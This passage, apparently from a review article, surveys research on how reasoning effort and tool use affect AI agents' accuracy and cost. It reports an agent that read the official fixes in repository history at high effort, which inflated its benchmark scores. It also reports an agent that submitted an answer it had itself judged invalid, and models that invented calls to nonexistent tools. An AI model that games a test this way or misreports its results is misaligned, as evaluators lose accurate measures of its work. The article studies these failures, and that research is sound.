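A high limit from the start led to aimless exploration. When a long run happens to succeed, training also rewards every random link the agent clicked along the way. With a rising limit, the agent first learned short routes and later began to backtrack and run new searches. Its reasoning at each step became shorter as its runs became longer.

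Extra exploration did not help on every site. On Amazon and GitHub, the agent trained with the rising limit did much worse than the one trained with 10 steps, partly because it left the site to search the web instead of using the site's own filters. In another failure, the agent had to find a GitHub repository from 2022. It wrote that the one it had found dated from 2021 and did not qualify, then submitted it anyway. Shen and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning might prevent such mistakes, but here the agent had already reasoned correctly and failed to act on its conclusion.

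### What overthinking means

An agent can also reason when it should look. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, define overthinking as relying too heavily on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback. They collected about 4,000 runs by 19 models on SWE-bench Verified and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score each run from 0 to 10. The score covered three habits:

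- **Analysis paralysis:** the agent keeps planning and hardly acts.
- **Rogue actions:** it sends several dependent actions at once without waiting for the first result.
- **Premature disengagement:** it stops because it has predicted the outcome without checking it.

Models with higher scores repaired less software. Each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower among reasoning models and 16 percentage points lower among the others. Reasoning models scored 3.5 on average and the others 2.2, a ratio of 1.6, although the paper's text gives the ratio as nearly three.

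These correlations do not show that thinking caused the failures. A model that can't make sense of the code will fail more often and may also flounder in ways that raise its overthinking score. In the one direct comparison of effort levels, more reasoning was associated with less overthinking. OpenAI's o1 scored 2.8 at low effort and 2.4 at high effort, while its success rate rose from 21.0% to 29.1%. The score therefore seems to measure how much a model neglects results more than how long it reasons. It could hardly have measured the length of o1's reasoning, because OpenAI hides that reasoning and the judge saw only the model's actions.

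The format of the tool calls made a larger difference. When o1 at high effort used its built-in tool-call format instead of writing calls as ordinary text, its overthinking score fell to 1.1 and its success rate rose to 47.7%. On a separate test of tool use, the same change raised its score only from 36% to 41%, so the size of the first gain may be specific to that setup.

Cuadron and colleagues also saved money by running o1 twice at low effort and keeping whichever run had the lower overthinking score. This solved 27.3% of tasks for $800, compared with 29.1% for $1,400 at high effort. The $800 is exactly the price of two runs, so it leaves out the cost of having the judge read them.

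### What the effort setting changes

Many providers let developers set how much effort a model puts into a task, the setting Anthropic lowered in Claude Code in March 2026. Raising it usually increases both thinking and acting. On *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents as coworkers in a simulated organisation, agents at higher effort used up to 57 times as many reasoning tokens per run and took up to 3.8 times as many turns. Going from low to the highest effort raised Claude Opus 5.5's success rate by 26.3 points and GPT-6.2 Astra's by 13.5. Because the agents also acted more, these gains can't be credited to reasoning alone.

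In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) looked at what the extra actions were for by running eight models at different effort levels on tests that included Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, a demanding set of software repairs. On repairs that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every level, going from low to the highest effort increased its average number of model calls from 14.7 to 28.4 and its cost from $0.27 to $1.24. Much of the added activity was checking. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 solved either way, its verification steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3 per run.

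Higher effort also led agents to look for existing answers more often. Some repositories in SWE-Bench Pro contained the official fix in their history. GPT-5.6 Sol read the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at the highest. After the researchers removed the history and restricted network access, the model's success rate at the highest effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Some of the apparent benefit of more reasoning had come from finding existing fixes.

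Turning reasoning off did not always save money. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 model calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort. Tool calls did replace a separate stage of written reasoning, but the runs without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), another test of tool use, higher effort raised the share of episodes that Gemini 3.1 Pro completed from 55% to 100%. Its token use hardly changed because it made fewer failed searches.

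Agents sometimes get worse results at higher reasoning effort. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), higher effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons, all with models from 2025. Sun and colleagues found that when they raised GPT-5.6 Sol's effort from high to the top level, it solved five Terminal-Bench tasks that it had failed before, but failed eight that it had solved. However, they ran each task only once per level, and in a separate experiment with repeated runs, such losses occurred about as often as expected by chance.

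The harm is clearer with Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports that high effort improved five of six models but lowered Kimi's overall score by 3.7 points. Its largest reported loss was on 28 tasks that tested initiative by requiring the agent to notice a problem nobody had assigned to it. It passed 52% of runs at the default setting and 27% at high effort. At high effort it wrote 26% more but made 54 tool calls per run instead of 89, so it read less of the shared workspace, which contained the problem.

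Sun and colleagues found that models could not reliably choose their own effort level from a task's description. They recommend starting at the lowest level and switching to the highest only after a check shows the attempt failed. This strategy did at least as well as always using the highest level, for every model and test, and cost less for most of the commercial models. It requires a dependable check, such as a good test suite, and some of its success comes from the second attempt itself.

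### A tool that looked in the wrong place

Mehta (2026), in *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, compared the effects of increasing reasoning effort and adding a tool. Agents followed one specification to build 90 versions of a web application, a shared board where a team posts and sorts notes. A person tested 14 features of each version and described any fault to the agent without suggesting a fix.

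With Claude Opus 4.7 at high effort, 5 of 18 versions worked perfectly on the first try. At the next level up, xHigh, 16 of 18 did, and the number of corrections fell from 16 to 3. By contrast, giving the agent a tool for operating the application in a browser raised the median cost by 42% at high effort and 68% at xHigh, without clearly improving how well the application worked.

The browser tool couldn't detect the most common fault. In 40 of the 90 runs, the application failed on the first attempt to run it in Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs. A browser can show a misplaced button, but not why a program won't build. As Mehta acknowledges, a tool that built and started the Docker package might have caught these faults. Every agent could already run commands, so the study doesn't show how agents would perform without tools.

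The effort result is also less straightforward than the paper's title suggests. In runs with neither the browser tool nor a request for attractive design, the number of perfect versions rose from 2 of 6 at high effort to 6 of 6 at xHigh, while the median output stayed about the same, at 46,000 and 45,000 tokens. In a later batch with a one-paragraph request for attractive design, only 1 of 6 versions was perfect at each level. Including that batch lowers the overall rate of perfect versions from 28% to 25% at high effort and from 89% to 71% at xHigh. The difference is still large, but it comes from one model, one application and one human tester.

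### The cost of reading everything again

Most of the browser tool's extra cost came from rereading. At high effort, Opus 4.7 reread a median of 2.3 million tokens of stored context without the tool and 5.3 million with it, while its output fell slightly. Screenshots and other results stay in the context, so the model rereads them in every later round. The budget formula at the start of this section doesn't include this rereading.

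Su, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, propose a measure that includes it. They express the cost of a run in units of one token of input:

$$\text{cost} = \sum_{i}\left(P_i + \kappa\, L_i\, W_i\right)$$

In round $i$, the model processes $P_i$ tokens of context and then writes $W_i$ tokens, and $L_i$ is the length of the context when it starts writing. The constant $\kappa$ depends on the model and the hardware, and is about 0.002 for Qwen3-32B. Each new token takes more work to write as the context grows, because the computer has to load stored data about the whole context. With 2,000 tokens of context, writing 500 tokens takes $0.002 \times 2{,}000 \times 500 = 2{,}000$ units of work. With 20,000 tokens of context, it takes 20,000 units, plus 20,000 for reading. A long search result therefore adds work to all later reasoning, as well as the work of reading it.

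In a test on a busy server, this measure correlated at 0.93 with the time the model took, whereas the number of output tokens correlated at −0.38. The measure assumes the server loses its stored computation at every tool call, so it overstates the work for services that keep it.

Su and colleagues then looked for wasteful patterns. The table shows how often each pattern appeared in the setting where it was most distinct, and how much more runs with it cost than runs without it.

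| Pattern | Model and test | Share of runs | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching an answer in writing, then running code to confirm it | Qwen3-235B, MATH500 | 81% | 1.77× |
| Using both search and Python | DeepSeek-V3.1, WebInstruct | 59% | 2.42× |
| Running code that returns an error or nothing | Qwen2.5-72B, AIME 2024 | 33% | 2.15× |
| Writing calls in the wrong format | Tongyi DeepResearch, SimpleQA | 100% | – |

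Failed and malformed calls are wasteful, but the other two patterns are less clearly so. Confirming an answer may be unnecessary, but it can also catch a mistake the model was confident about. On WebInstruct, a set of questions from many subjects, the researchers prompted models to search first and then compute when a problem was complex, so DeepSeek-V3.1 was following instructions when it used both tools. It may also have used both more often on problems that would have taken more work anyway.

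They also compared versions of Qwen3-235B with and without a thinking mode. On the 2025 AIME, the thinking version scored 80.0% and the non-thinking version 63.3%, at 1.8 times the cost. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the thinking version scored 81.7% and the non-thinking version 85.1%, at nearly three times the cost. This roughly fits the distinction between computation and information, since an agent with a search engine needs to find the fact and has little to work out.

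### Which part of a system should think

In some systems, a coordinator makes the plan and helper agents carry out parts of it. Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, turned thinking on and off separately for each role. They used Qwen3-8B for every role, with one helper each for searching the web, running code and reading files. The times in the table are averages over GAIA and four other tests.

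| Who thinks | GAIA score | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12.7% | 7.9 |
| Helpers only | 15.8% | 14.0 |
| Coordinator only | 23.0% | 8.5 |
| Everyone | 24.8% | 10.6 |

Nearly all of the gain came from the coordinator's thinking. The last two scores differ by only three questions out of 165. The coordinator's thinking also added little time, because better plans reduced the average number of tool calls from 2.7 to 1.1. When the helpers thought, they added a chain of thought to every call without reducing the number of calls. With a thinking coordinator, even replacing the helpers with models about a fifth of the size left the GAIA score at 23.0%.

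In one task, the coordinator had to find what a character says in an online video. Without thinking, it called a nonexistent video tool and repeated the call 15 times until it ran out of turns. With thinking, it noticed it had no such tool and found the line with one web search. Thinking could also do harm, as when the coordinator concluded, without trying to open a source, that it was inaccessible.

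### Calls to tools that do not exist

Training a model to think before it acts can make it invent tool calls more often. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) wrote requests that each required a particular tool, then withheld that tool. In one test of 296 requests, the model had no tools. In another, it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The correct response was to say it could not help.

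The researchers trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B to use tools, with the same data and rewards, but required only one to write a thought before each tool call.

| Training | Invented a tool when it had none | Invented or misused a tool when it had an irrelevant one | Reward on ordinary tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Calls without thoughts | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
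| Thoughts, then calls | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

Yin and colleagues link the increase in invented calls most closely to the reasoning step. But the version with thoughts also learned the ordinary tasks much better, so it may have learned more firmly that a tool call is the expected response. That can't be the whole explanation, because training on GSM8K problems without tools also made invented calls more common.

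Turning on thinking in an already trained model had a smaller effect. When Qwen3-8B had no tools, it invented one on 4.1% of requests with thinking off and 5.4% with it on, a difference of about four requests. When it had an irrelevant tool, the rate rose from 36.2% to 56.8%, and for Qwen3-32B it rose from 46.6% to 50.7%. The coordinator that noticed its missing video tool was also Qwen3-8B, so thinking can help a model recognize that a call is impossible, but it can also make the model more likely to attempt one.

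The problem was hard to undo. An instruction to use only the tools provided in the prompt lowered the rate of invented tools only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of good and bad responses, in which the good ones admitted that a tool was missing, lowered it to 55.8%, still well above the original model's 34.8%. The reward on ordinary tool tasks also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34.
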